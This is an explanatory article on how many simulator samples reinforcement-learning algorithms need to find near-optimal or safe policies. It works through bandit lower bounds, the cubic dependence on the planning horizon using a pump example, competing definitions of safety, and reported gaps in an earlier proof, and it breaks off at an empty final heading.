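# How many samples it takes to learn a safe policy from a simulator: lower bounds in actions, horizon and utility gaps

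## The learning problem and the quantities in the bounds

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions. A program observes the state of a system, picks an action, observes the next state, and picks again. It usually has to learn the effects of its actions from samples. Sample complexity is the number of samples it needs before its choices can come with a guarantee. Much of the theory of sample complexity assumes that the program can call a simulator at will, and counts each call as one sample.

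The number of samples needed matters for safety because some proposals for trusting an automated decision-maker depend on it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider a program that makes the kind of decisions a parliament makes about tax rates and public spending. They derive how many simulator calls and how many ballots from the population are enough to guarantee that its decisions are close to the best available.

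### A pump with three settings

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a utility for each step (most papers call it a reward) and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(·|s,a) over the next state. That distribution depends only on the current state and action.

As a small example, a worn pump has two states, running and failed, and once it fails it never runs again. Each step is worth 1 if the pump is running at the start of the step and 0 otherwise. The operator has three settings, which differ only in the probability q that a running pump is still running one step later: 0.92 for setting 1, 0.90 for setting 2 and 0.94 for setting 3. These numbers follow the pattern of a construction that Zurek and Chen (2026) use in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* to prove a lower bound.

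A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value is the expected sum of all future utilities, where a utility t steps ahead counts only γ^t times its face value. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is 10 steps, and a pump that never failed would have a value of 10. The value V of staying with one setting follows from a single equation. The present step brings 1, and with probability q the pump is running a step later, in exactly the position from which it started, so

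V = 1 + γqV, and hence V = 1/(1 − γq).

| Setting | Chance q of running on | Value if used at every step | Chance of failing within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 5.81 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 5.26 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 6.49 | 46% |

A 0.04 difference in q between settings 2 and 3 leads to a 23 percent difference in value because the pump faces the same risk at every step.

The learner knows the states, the actions, the utilities and γ, but not the transition probabilities. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, justify assuming known utilities by noting that they are easier to learn than the transitions and do not affect the leading terms of the sample count. The learner learns about the probabilities from the simulator, which the literature calls a generative model. In each call, the learner chooses any state and action,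 and the simulator returns an independent draw of the next state. A hundred calls for "running, setting 2" return "running" about 90 times and "failed" about 10 times. The sample complexity is the total number of calls.

The simplest way to use the simulator is to call it equally often for every state and action, treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and compute the best policy for that estimated problem. Zurek and Chen analyse this method, which they call the plug-in approach. A hundred calls per setting would be too few for the pump's operator, because the typical error of an estimated q would be about 0.03, larger than the 0.02 difference between settings 1 and 3.

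### What "needed" and "enough" mean

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable value in every state. For the pump, the best value is 6.49. Setting 1 loses 0.68 and setting 2 loses 1.23, so with ε = 1, settings 1 and 3 are ε-optimal and setting 2 is not. With ε = 0.5, only setting 3 is ε-optimal, apart from policies that mix in a little of the other settings.

Samples can be unrepresentative, so a learner can guarantee an ε-optimal policy only up to some failure probability δ. If δ = 0.05, an average of at least 95 in every 100 runs of the whole procedure must produce an ε-optimal policy.

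The statement "at least N samples are needed" then means that for every algorithm that draws fewer than N samples, there is some problem in the class on which its output has probability greater than δ of not being ε-optimal. Reversing the order, to say that some single problem defeats every such algorithm, would make the statement false. A program that prints "setting 3" without drawing any samples is correct for the pump in the table, but wrong for a twin pump in which settings 2 and 3 have swapped their probabilities. A lower bound therefore needs a class of problems that look alike but have different answers. Many problems in the class may still be easy. If one setting destroyed the pump at once and another kept it going for years, a few samples would be enough.

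Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, set out this order carefully. They define an algorithm as correct on a class of MDPs if it reaches the stated accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ on every member of the class, and then claim that every correct algorithm needs at least a certain number of transitions. This is still the right logical form to use, although their theorem is about estimating the value of each action rather than returning a policy, and Zurek and Chen report gaps in the proof of the version published in 2013.

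"N samples suffice" means that some algorithm, usually one that the paper names, succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem in the class once it has N samples. Another algorithm might need far fewer. The number that the best possible algorithm needs lies between the necessary number and the sufficient one, and theorists regard a question as settled when both grow at the same rate.

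Lower and upper bounds on the number of samples needed can grow at the same rate and still be very far apart. For learners that fix in advance how many samples to draw for each state-action pair, Zurek and Chen prove lower and upper bounds that match up to constant factors. With two states, three actions, γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 24 samples in total and the upper bound is about 6 billion. Nearly all of that difference comes from constants, which Zurek and Chen did not try to optimize. Bounds of this kind are useful for estimating how the requirement changes when the horizon doubles or the number of actions triples, but they are a poor guide to how many samples to collect.

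Necessary and sufficient numbers of samples are easy to confuse because both are written as "at least". Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, state two theorems with almost the same inequality, D ≥ some expression, where D is the total number of samples. In one theorem the inequality is a condition, and if D satisfies it, their algorithm returns a safe and nearly optimal policy. In the other it is the conclusion, and any learner that always succeeds must have used at least that many samples.

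Berdoz and Wattenhofer's main theorem assumes a condition of the form K ≥ ..., where K is the number of draws from their model of society. That many draws are sufficient for one planning method. The theorem does not show that every automated policymaker needs that many to do well, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave room for a more efficient method in future work.

### What a "safe policy" can mean

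Papers in this field attach the word "safe" to at least five different properties:

- The policy's value is within a margin ε of the best achievable, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer call "probably approximately aligned" when it holds with probability at least 1 − δ and the utilities aggregate those of a whole society.
- The policy takes no action that leads to states from which good outcomes are out of reach, so that after each of its actions the best possible continuation is still worth at least some set amount on average; this is what Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves mean by "safe".
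- The policy's expected total cost stays within a limit, as in the constrained MDPs that Vaswani and colleagues study.
- The probability of a disaster, for instance of a total cost above some threshold, stays within a limit, as Lu and Yi require.
- The learner does no harm while it is still learning, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes precise as an expected-cost limit on every policy that the learner executes along the way.

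The list could be longer, since *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations of the safety constraint alone and mentions others, such as requiring that the learner can always return to a safe starting state.

Even for the pump, a policy can have one of these properties without the other. Setting 3 is optimal, so it is ε-optimal for every ε, but the pump fails within ten steps 46 percent of the time. An operator who tolerates at most a 10 percent chance of failure over that period has no safe setting. Near-optimality amounts to safety only if the utilities give the harm its proper weight. Now suppose the operator requires only that each action leave a best continuation worth at least 5 on average. Setting 2 meets this requirement with 5.84, because the calculation assumes a switch to setting 3 from the next step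 on. A policy that always uses setting 2 is therefore "safe" in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sense, even though it loses 1.23 relative to the optimum.

Limits on expected cost also differ from limits on probability. Suppose one policy spends exactly one step in a dangerous state in every run, and another spends a hundred steps there in one run out of a hundred. Both average one dangerous step per run, but the probability of entering a dangerous state during a run is 100 percent under the first policy and 1 percent under the second. The expected number of dangerous steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a tight enough limit on the expectation also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out a cost function for which this implication holds, and notes that the two requirements are still not equivalent, because a policy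 can meet the probability limit and break the limit on expected cost. A sample count proved for one definition of "safe" therefore does not automatically apply to another.

### Three quantities that go by the name of "gap"

The bounds also depend on a few numbers that describe the problem, and papers are liable to call several of them a gap.

The utility range ΔU is the difference between the highest and lowest utility that one step can yield. It is 1 for the pump. A wider range requires more samples for the same ε, because each observed outcome can move the average further from its true value. Changing the units of utility scales ΔU and ε by the same factor, so the number of samples stays the same.

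The action gap Δ of an action a in a state s is the value lost by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. It equals V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where V*(s) is the best achievable value from s and Q*(s,a) is the best achievable value from s when the first action is a. For the pump, the gap is 0.12 for setting 1 and 0.23 for setting 2, much smaller than the losses of 0.68 and 1.23 from using those settings all the time. A learner that has to identify the best action needs more samples when the action gap is smaller. For a learner that only has to be ε-optimal, this increase is limited, because confusing two nearly equal actions loses little value. If every action a policy takes has a gap of at most (1−γ)ε, the losses over the whole effective horizon add up to at most ε, so the policy is already ε-optimal.

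The safety margin is the slack with which some policy can meet the safety requirement. Suppose the operator demands an expected discounted running time of at least 6. Setting 3 delivers 6.49, so the margin is 0.49. Vaswani and colleagues write ζ for this margin and call it the Slater constant, after the condition in optimization theory. If the operator instead demands that the pump fail within ten steps with probability at most 50 percent, setting 3 meets the demand with about 4 percentage points to spare. A margin in probability is written ρ. (Lu and Yi use ζ for the failure probability, and δ for the probability of disaster that the operator allows.) A smaller margin means more samples, at least for a learner that may not break the limit at all, because it has to distinguish policies just inside the limit from policies just outside. Vaswani and colleagues show that the sufficient number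 of samples no longer depends on ζ when the learner may violate the limit by up to ε.

### Why theorists assume a simulator

Few real systems come with a perfect simulator that can start from any state on request. Feng (2021), in a doctoral thesis, counts such a simulator among "the most idealized sample oracles". A learner that acts in the world has to reach a state before it can find out what happens there, and some states are hard to reach. The simulator removes this difficulty because the learner can start from any state it chooses. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, describe the result as planning "decoupled from the complexity of exploration".

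A lower bound for learners with a simulator also holds for learners that must act in the world, because a simulator learner can imitate an acting one. It tracks the state the acting learner would be in, simulates the action that learner would choose there, updates the state to the one returned, and repeats. If the acting learner is allowed to start over, the imitator goes back to the starting state. Each step in the world takes one simulator call. An acting learner that succeeded in fewer than N steps would therefore yield a simulator learner that succeeds in fewer than N calls, which a lower bound of N calls rules out.

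The argument holds only if the lower bound covers the same class of problems and allows the simulator learner to sample adaptively. A lower bound that relies on pumps that fail permanently does not automatically apply to a learner that faces only systems from which it can always recover. Adaptive sampling is needed because an acting learner's next state depends on what has happened so far, so a simulator learner that imitates it must choose later calls based on earlier results. A lower bound for fixed sampling, where the number of draws per state and action is set in advance, does not cover such a learner. Zurek and Chen's own lower bound for discounted problems assumes fixed sampling, but they also list an older one, by Feng and colleagues from 2020, that holds for adaptive learners and is weaker only by a logarithmic factor.

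Sufficient sample sizes do not carry over in this way. An operator with one real pump on setting 1 can expect to observe 12 or 13 steps, including the failure, and none after it.

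## Why the number of samples grows with the number of actions

The simplest decision problem has a single state. The learner chooses among A actions, each simulator call returns a success or a failure, and the only unknown is each action's probability of success. This is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with different odds. No action affects what happens later, so the horizon is irrelevant.

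In *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved that every learner that reliably finds an ε-optimal action needs on the order of (A/ε²)·log(1/δ) samples. In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) described an algorithm whose sample requirement grows at the same rate. Logarithms here and below are natural.

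### One baseline and nine rivals

Suppose there are ten actions. One of them, the baseline, succeeds with probability 0.55, and each of the nine rivals succeeds with probability 0.5. This base problem has nine variants, one for each rival. In variant 4, for instance, rival 4 succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other probabilities stay the same.

The learner must return an action whose success probability is less than 0.05 below the best, with δ = 0.05. Only the baseline is good enough in the base problem, and only rival 4 is good enough in variant 4. The bound below holds even for a learner that is given the full list of ten problems but not told which one it faces.

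To be right in both the base problem and variant 4, a learner has to find out whether rival 4 succeeds half the time or slightly more often. Sampling the other nine actions cannot help, because their success probabilities are the same in both problems.

### How much evidence a draw carries

A success of rival 4 is 1.2 times as likely in variant 4 as in the base problem (0.6 against 0.5). A failure is 1.25 times as likely in the base problem (0.5 against 0.4). The logarithms of these ratios measure the evidence from each draw, and they add up over repeated draws. If the base problem is the true one, successes and failures are equally common, and the average evidence in its favour is

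0.5·log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 per draw.

This average is the KL divergence between the two distributions. For two outcomes, with success probability p in the true problem and q in the alternative, the general formula is

kl(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)).

The learner's whole run is a sequence of such draws. A lemma in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) shows that the KL divergence between the runs that two problems produce is the sum, over all actions, of the expected number of draws of each action times its KL divergence per draw. This holds even if the learner picks each action based on earlier outcomes. Only rival 4 differs between the base problem and variant 4, so the total is 0.0204·E[N₄], where E[N₄] is the expected number of times the learner draws rival 4 in the base problem.

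It remains to find how much evidence the learner needs. Its final answer depends only on its run, perhaps with some coin flips of its own, so the answer cannot separate the two problems better than the run does. Consider the event that the learner returns the baseline. A correct learner does this with probability at least 0.95 in the base problem and at most 0.05 in variant 4. The KL divergence between a 95 percent chance and a 5 percent chance is 0.9·log(19), or 2.65. In general it is kl(δ, 1−δ), which equals (1−2δ)·log((1−δ)/δ). Therefore

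E[N₄]·kl(0.5, 0.6) ≥ kl(δ, 1−δ), and E[N₄] ≥ 2.65/0.0204 ≈ 130.

After 130 draws, an estimated success rate is typically off by about 0.044, a little under half of the 0.1 difference the learner has to detect, so the figure is plausible.

This step is the change-of-measure inequality. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved it in a general form that also covers learners that decide when to stop. The underlying idea is to change the parameters of a problem until a good algorithm would have to behave completely differently, then ask how the algorithm could have detected the change. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) credits Lai and Robbins with popularizing this idea in 1985. The inequality also applies when each action has safety properties that need their own tests. In *Constrained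 Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025), each draw tests either an action's performance or one of its constraints, and the inequality sums over every combination of action and test.

### Adding up the actions

The same inequality holds for each of the other eight rivals. All nine inequalities concern the same runs in the base problem, so we can add them, and the expected number of draws is at least 9 × 130, or about 1,170. The baseline adds nothing to this count because its success probability never changes.

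The table shows how the necessary number responds when one feature of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Draws per rival | Draws of all rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten actions, gap 0.05, δ = 0.05) | 130 | 1,168 |
| Twenty actions | 130 | 2,467 |
| Gap of 0.025 (success rates 0.525, 0.5 and 0.55) | 527 | 4,746 |
| δ = 0.001 | 338 | 3,039 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples, while making the failure probability fifty times smaller multiplies it by only 2.6. Both effects follow from the formula. If the baseline is better than the rivals by ε, the raised rival has to gain 2ε, and kl(0.5, 0.5+2ε) is close to 8ε². For small δ, kl(δ, 1−δ) is close to log(1/δ). The number of samples is then about (A−1)·log(1/δ)/(8ε²), which is the bound of order (A/ε²)·log(1/δ).

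The growth is linear in A because any rival could be the good one, and a draw of one rival gives no information about another. Choosing draws cleverly does not change this. Even when the baseline is the right answer, the learner makes its 1,170 draws to rule out nine false alternatives.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis used the same pattern of baseline and rivals but bounded the ratio of the two probabilities of a run directly, by showing that in at least a quarter of runs the draws from a rarely sampled rival are typical. Earlier lower bounds either covered only two actions with a fixed number of draws or required δ to be larger than 1/A. Their bound allows adaptive sampling and arbitrarily small δ, but its constants are much weaker than those of the KL argument. With the constants in their proof, the bound applies only when δ is below about 0.0046, and for δ = 0.001 it requires 5.5 draws per rival,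 compared with 338 in the table.

### An algorithm that grows at the same rate

A lower bound does not show whether any learner can match it. The obvious method is to draw every action equally often and return the one with the best average. Even-Dar and colleagues call this the naive algorithm, and it succeeds with 4/ε²·log(2A/δ) draws per action. The extra A appears inside the logarithm because any of the A−1 other actions might have a high average by chance. To keep the total chance of a mistake below δ, the method has to keep each action's chance below δ/A.

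Their median elimination algorithm avoids the extra factor by working in rounds:

1. Set the first round's error allowance ε₁ to ε/4 and its failure allowance δ₁ to δ/2.
2. Draw every surviving action 4/ε₁²·log(3/δ₁) times.
3. Discard the actions whose averages fall below the median.
4. Multiply the error allowance by 3/4, halve the failure allowance, and repeat with the survivors until one action remains.

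A round succeeds if the best action, or another within ε₁ of it, finishes in the upper half. An action is bad if it is more than ε₁ worse than the best. With this many draws, the best action's average is too low by more than ε₁/2 with probability at most δ₁/3. Otherwise, each bad action has at most a δ₁/3 chance of overtaking it, so the expected number that do is at most Aδ₁/3. The round can then fail only if at least A/2 bad actions overtake the best one, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most 2δ₁/3. The total probability of failure is therefore at most δ₁, regardless of the number of actions.

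The allowances add up to no more than ε and δ over all rounds. Each round has half as many actions as the last and samples each of them 16/9 times as often, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Each round therefore uses about 8/9 as many samples as the last, and the total over all rounds is a constant times (A/ε²)·log(1/δ).

This settles the rate, but median elimination is a poor choice for ten actions. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the naive method takes about 9,600 draws per action, while median elimination takes about 122,600 per action in its first round alone. The naive method would need that many only with more than 10³¹ actions. Median elimination is valuable because it shows that the lower bound for adaptive learners in the bandit cannot include a factor of log A.

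### When the logarithm includes the number of actions

Zurek and Chen prove that a learner with fixed sampling needs a number of samples proportional to SA·log(SA/δ), where S is the number of states, while the lower bounds they list for adaptive learners contain only log(1/δ).

Their proof compares the variants with each other and does not use the base problem. Suppose there are m variants, each with a different good action. In variant j the learner names action j with probability at least 1−δ, so the probabilities of all the wrong answers add up to at most δ. There are m−1 wrong answers, which leaves an average of at most δ/(m−1) for each. But in variant k the learner has to name action k with probability at least 1−δ. Averaged over the possible choices of k, the evidence that separates variant k from variant j must therefore be at least

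kl(1−δ, δ/(m−1)),

which grows like log(m/δ). The bandit argument above needed only enough evidence to bring a probability of 1−δ down to δ.

Variants j and k differ only in actions j and k, so the evidence that separates them comes from the nⱼ draws of action j and the nₖ draws of action k. To count all the draws, Zurek and Chen add up the KL divergences over all pairs of variants. Every nⱼ appears equally often in that sum, so it bounds the total number of draws.

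With the success rates of the running example and δ = 0.05, the pairwise argument gives an average of at least 225 draws per rival when there are 900 variants, and 389 when there are a million. The base-problem argument gives 130 for any number of variants. With nine variants, the pairwise argument gives only 114, because two actions contribute to each comparison, so the base-problem argument gives the stronger bound.

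The counting step relies on fixed sampling, where the learner sets nₖ in advance and so uses the same nₖ in every variant. An adaptive learner can draw action k heavily in variant k, where the early results look promising, and lightly in the others. The extra log m then applies to a few promising actions instead of all m. Median elimination does this by drawing each surviving action more times. Its total number of draws is the same in every run, but it is still adaptive because earlier results determine which actions it draws.

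Azar and colleagues had claimed the larger logarithm for adaptive learners too, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in their proof. One gap is that the proof treats errors on different actions as independent once the number of draws of each action is given. Under adaptive sampling, the number of draws can depend on earlier results, which makes the errors dependent.

The difference is small compared with the linear factor. With a million state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, log(SA/δ) is 16.8 and log(1/δ) is 3.0, so the logarithm raises the requirement per pair by a factor of 5.6. It is less clear than in the bandit whether an adaptive learner can avoid this whole increase when there are many states. Even-Dar and colleagues run median elimination separately in each state, which removes the log A but leaves a log S, and their bound grows faster with the horizon than Zurek and Chen's.

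### From one state to many

Even-Dar and colleagues extend the lower bound to S states by putting a separate bandit in each one. Every action leaves the state unchanged, and samples from one state give no information about the others. An ε-optimal policy has to do well in every state, so the learner must solve all S bandits.

Zurek and Chen instead use a problem with S states, one of which is a permanent failure state. Each of the other S−1 states has a baseline action and A−1 alternatives, and exactly one of the (S−1)(A−1) alternatives across these states is better than its baseline. The pump with three settings in the previous section is one state of such a problem, with setting 1 as the baseline and setting 3 as the better action. With 100 pumps that have ten settings each, any of 900 settings could be the better one. If each needed 130 draws, as in the bandit example, the total would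 be about 117,000.

The definition allows a policy to mix actions, which affects this count. In the bandit, a half-and-half mixture of the baseline and rival 4 loses only 0.025 in either the base problem or variant 4, so the proof needs a tighter accuracy than the gap between the actions. Zurek and Chen set the accuracy so that a successful policy must put more than two thirds of its probability on the best action in every state, which identifies the planted action.

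The argument also depends on the requirement that the policy be good "in every state". If only the average over 100 equally likely starting states counted, missing one planted action worth 0.05 would lower that average by 0.0005, and a learner could ignore it. Proving a lower bound for average performance would require planting good actions in many states at once.

### When fewer samples are enough

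Linear growth depends on the learner knowing of no relationship between the actions' success rates. Suppose the nine rivals form three groups of three, and the learner knows that all members of a group have the same success rate. A draw of any member is then evidence about all three. The change-of-measure inequality requires 130 draws per group rather than per rival, so the total falls from about 1,170 to 390.

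Approximate similarity between actions also reduces the testing needed. If a dial has 100 positions and the success rates of neighbouring positions differ by at most 0.005, testing ten evenly spaced positions is enough to estimate every other position's success rate to within 0.025, plus any error in the tests themselves. Dividing the same range more finely adds actions without requiring more tests. This saving depends on neighbouring positions being similar, so the tests could miss a single position with an exceptional success rate, like the one in each variant.

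Knowing the best achievable success rate reduces the expected number of draws. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider a learner that is given all the success rates but not which action has which. It can run median elimination with a failure probability of up to one half, test the winner, and start again if the winner falls short of the known best rate. Only the test needs high confidence, so the expected number of draws is of the order (A + log(1/δ))/ε². This is still linear in A, but A no longer multiplies log(1/δ). The reduction applies only to the average. If every run must stay below a fixed maximum length, the learner again needs on the order of (A/ε²)·log(1/δ) draws.

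The most direct way to reduce the number of samples is to remove actions before learning. If an operator can rule out seven of the nine rivals on engineering grounds, two remain and the number of samples needed drops to 260. This saves samples only if those grounds do not come from the simulator, since any samples used to rule out actions count too. Discarding actions during learning also helps in practice. In experiments by Even-Dar and colleagues on random problems with 20 states and 50 actions per state, it took 40 to 50 percent fewer samples than a standard method. It does not change the worst case, because the learner has to sample an action before it has evidence for discarding it.

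A designer can also restrict the learner to a class of policies fixed in advance. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies learners that look for the best policy in such a class. With a simulator, the worst-case number of samples then depends on a property of the class alone, which Li calls its spanning capacity. The guarantee is weaker because the learner only comes close to the best policy in the class. If the designer has left out every good policy, the learner can't find one by taking more samples.

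## Why a longer planning horizon costs so much more

When actions have lasting effects, unlike in a bandit, the number of samples needed also depends on how far ahead the learner plans. It grows faster with the horizon than with the number of states or actions. In discounted problems, it grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so a horizon ten times as long requires about a thousand times as many samples, while ten times as many actions require about ten times as many.

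### A problem about survival

The pump with three settings belongs to the family of problems in Zurek and Chen's lower-bound proof, and it shows where the cube comes from. Every state except the permanent failure state pays 1 per step whatever the action. The actions differ only in their survival probability, the chance of staying in the paying state for one more step. It is γ for an ordinary action, γ + ε'/2 for the baseline and γ + ε' for the single planted action, where

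ε' = (1−γ)²ε.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 4, these are the pump's 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94.

Every action in this family of problems gives the same immediate utility, so the learner only has to find the one that delays an irreversible failure the longest. Learning to keep a system out of unrecoverable states is therefore close to the worst case.

The cube follows in two steps. The first is to find how strongly the value depends on the survival probability q. The value of staying with one action is V = 1/(1−γq), and if q rises by a small amount x, V rises by about γV²x. One factor of V counts the discounted steps at which the extra chance of survival applies. The other is the value of a pump that keeps running, which is gained each time the extra chance saves it. At q = γ, V is 1/((1−γ)(1+γ)), roughly half the effective horizon, so the sensitivity γV² is of the order 1/(1−γ)². Two actions whose values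 differ by about ε therefore differ in survival probability by only about (1−γ)²ε, which explains the choice of ε'.

The second step is the evidence per draw. For small ε', the KL divergence between an ordinary action and a planted one is

kl(γ, γ+ε') ≈ ε'²/(2γ(1−γ)) = (1−γ)³ε²/(2γ).

Squaring ε' introduces a factor of (1−γ)⁴, which the division reduces to (1−γ)³. The power drops because failures are rare, and a given change in the probability of a rare event is easier to detect than the same change for an event that happens half the time. By the change-of-measure inequality, the number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the evidence each draw provides, so it grows like 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

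We can also derive the sample requirement by counting failures. An ordinary action fails with probability 1−γ per step, and the planted action's failure probability is lower by a relative amount of (1−γ)ε. Detecting this difference requires on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε²) failures. Each failure takes 1/(1−γ) draws on average to observe, so the total is on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) draws.

The table compares two horizons, both with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The learner must come within 0.06 of the best value, so it has to put more than half of its probability on the best action.

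| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Survival of ordinary, baseline and planted action | 0.90, 0.905, 0.91 | 0.99, 0.99005, 0.9901 |
| Value lost by an ordinary action against the baseline | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Evidence per draw | 0.00059 | 0.00000051 |
| Draws needed per ordinary action | 4,480 | 5.2 million |
| Expected failures among those draws | 448 | 52,000 |

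The requirement grows by a factor of 1,163 rather than 1,000 because the exact expressions contain terms whose effect shrinks as γ approaches 1. From γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999, the factor is about 1,015.

Part of this increase comes from holding ε fixed while the values grow. An error of 0.06 is about 1 percent of the value at the shorter horizon and about 0.1 percent at the longer one. If the operator relaxes the accuracy in proportion, to 0.6 at γ = 0.99, they need about 49,000 draws per ordinary action, eleven times as many as at γ = 0.9. At a fixed relative accuracy, the number of draws therefore grows roughly linearly with the horizon. The faster growth at fixed ε applies if a loss of a given size matters just as much when the values are larger.

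### Why the cube is also enough

A simple accounting of errors suggests that a learner would need a number of samples proportional to the fourth power of the effective horizon, h. One step's outcome can change the future value by up to h, so with n draws per state and action, the error in estimating that value is at most of the order h/√n. Errors build up over about h steps, which gives a total of h²/√n. Setting this equal to the target error ε gives n = h⁴/ε².

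Before 2012, this was the best upper bound for estimating the value of each action, and the best lower bound grew only with h². The h² bound comes from bandits like those Even-Dar and colleagues placed in separate states. An action's value there is h times its average utility, so the learner has to estimate that average to within ε/h, and none of its actions can end the stream of utilities. Azar and colleagues raised the lower bound to h³ by adding states that are likely to lead back to themselves, so that a small error in one probability affects every later step.

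They lowered the upper bound to the cube by tracking variances instead of ranges. The variance of the whole discounted sum of utilities obeys an equation of the same form as the value:

variance from here = variance due to the next step + γ² × expected variance from there on.

The whole sum lies between 0 and h, so its variance is at most h², or an average of about h for each of about h steps. A typical step then contributes an error of √(h/n) instead of h/√n, and h such errors add up to h^1.5/√n. Setting this equal to ε gives n = h³/ε².

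The pump illustrates the saving. At γ = 0.99 and q = 0.99, a running pump is worth about 50 and a failed one 0. Because failure has a probability of only 1 percent, the standard deviation of the next state's value is about 5. It would be 25 if the two outcomes were equally likely. An action that often led to failure would produce noisier draws, but a running pump would then fail too soon to be worth 50.

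### From accurate values to a good policy

A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can lose up to about h times the estimation error, where h is the horizon, because it can repeat a small mistake at every step. Making the estimates h times more accurate to compensate would take h² times as many samples, so the total would grow as h⁵. Agarwal and colleagues list this h⁵ bound for the 2013 journal version of Azar and colleagues' work, along with an h⁷ bound that Kearns and Singh published in 1999.

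Later work achieved cubic dependence on the horizon for policies over wider and wider ranges of the accuracy ε. The last column below shows the largest ε covered when the effective horizon is 100 and there are 1,000 states. A policy's value cannot exceed 100 in this case, so a range that extends to 100 covers every meaningful ε.

| Result with cubic growth | Method | Accuracy covered | Largest ε in the example |
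|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues (2013) | Plug-in | ε ≤ √(h/S) | 0.3 |
| Sidford and colleagues (2018) | Value iteration with reduced variance | ε ≤ 1 | 1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Plug-in | ε ≤ √h | 10 |
| Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) | Plug-in with slightly perturbed utilities | ε ≤ h | 100 |
| Zurek and Chen | Plug-in | ε ≤ h | 100 |

The range of ε matters because a bound that holds only for small ε doesn't cover a learner with few samples. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee requires at least about h² draws per state and action, or 10,000 in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reduced this minimum to about h draws, or 100. With fewer draws than that, no learner can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

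These proofs are difficult mainly because the learner uses the same samples to choose a policy and to judge it. A policy may look best partly because its samples were lucky. A straightforward argument that guards against luck for all policies at once gives a bound that grows with S² instead of S, because there are so many policies.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by analysing one state at a time. They replace the state with a permanent one that gives a fixed reward per step. The rest of the estimated problem then no longer depends on the draws from the original state, so standard probability bounds apply. The right fixed reward does depend on those draws, so they cover the plausible rewards with a fine grid, which adds a logarithm of the horizon to the bound. Zurek and Chen remove this logarithm by replacing the grid with two endpoints. They show that the quantity they need to control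 increases with the fixed reward, so its values at the endpoints bound its values in between.

For a learner with fixed sampling, Zurek and Chen's two theorems then read as follows:

- If the learner comes within ε/27 of the best value with probability at least 1−δ on every problem in the survival family, it must have used at least (SA/96)·log(SA/(8δ))/((1−γ)³ε²) draws. This holds for γ ≥ 1/2, δ ≤ 1/4 and ε up to half the effective horizon.
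- The plug-in approach returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ once it has about 37²·SA·log(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) draws, divided equally among the states and actions. This holds for every ε up to the effective horizon.

Both numbers are of the order SA·log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²), so no other class of discounted problems of the same size can be more than a constant factor harder for such a learner.

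### The gaps in the 2013 proof

For years, papers cited Azar and colleagues' lower bound as proof that the cubic dependence on the horizon is necessary. Agarwal and colleagues and Li and colleagues both rely on it when they call their algorithms optimal. Zurek and Chen find one other gap in the 2013 version, besides the independence problem under adaptive sampling described in the previous section. The 2012 version uses the same arguments on both points.

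The proof considers only learners that estimate each action's value from draws of that action alone, on the grounds that draws of different actions are independent. But independent draws can still give information about the same unknown number. In the problems as the 2012 paper states them, every action has survival probability p in one of two possible worlds and p + α in the other. A draw of any action is therefore evidence about all of them, and a learner could pool its draws. The total number of draws needed to tell the two worlds apart does not grow with the number of actions, so the factor SA in the bound does not follow.

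The repair is to give each action its own survival probability. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019) had already done this in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, while studying how much a learner gains from having a rough model in advance. In their construction, each action leads to its own machine, which gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down permanently. In the base problem, one machine in each group is worth 2ε more than the rest, and each variant raises one of the others at least 2ε above it. The learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) draws in expectation from each of these other machines.

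Their argument compares each variant with the base problem, so it applies to adaptive learners, and so do the figures for the two horizons above. When all actions have the same value in the rough model, the model doesn't help the learner, and the total number of samples is of order SA·log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²). The cubic growth is therefore proved for adaptive learners too, though the larger logarithm is not.

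### What the constants mean for a budget

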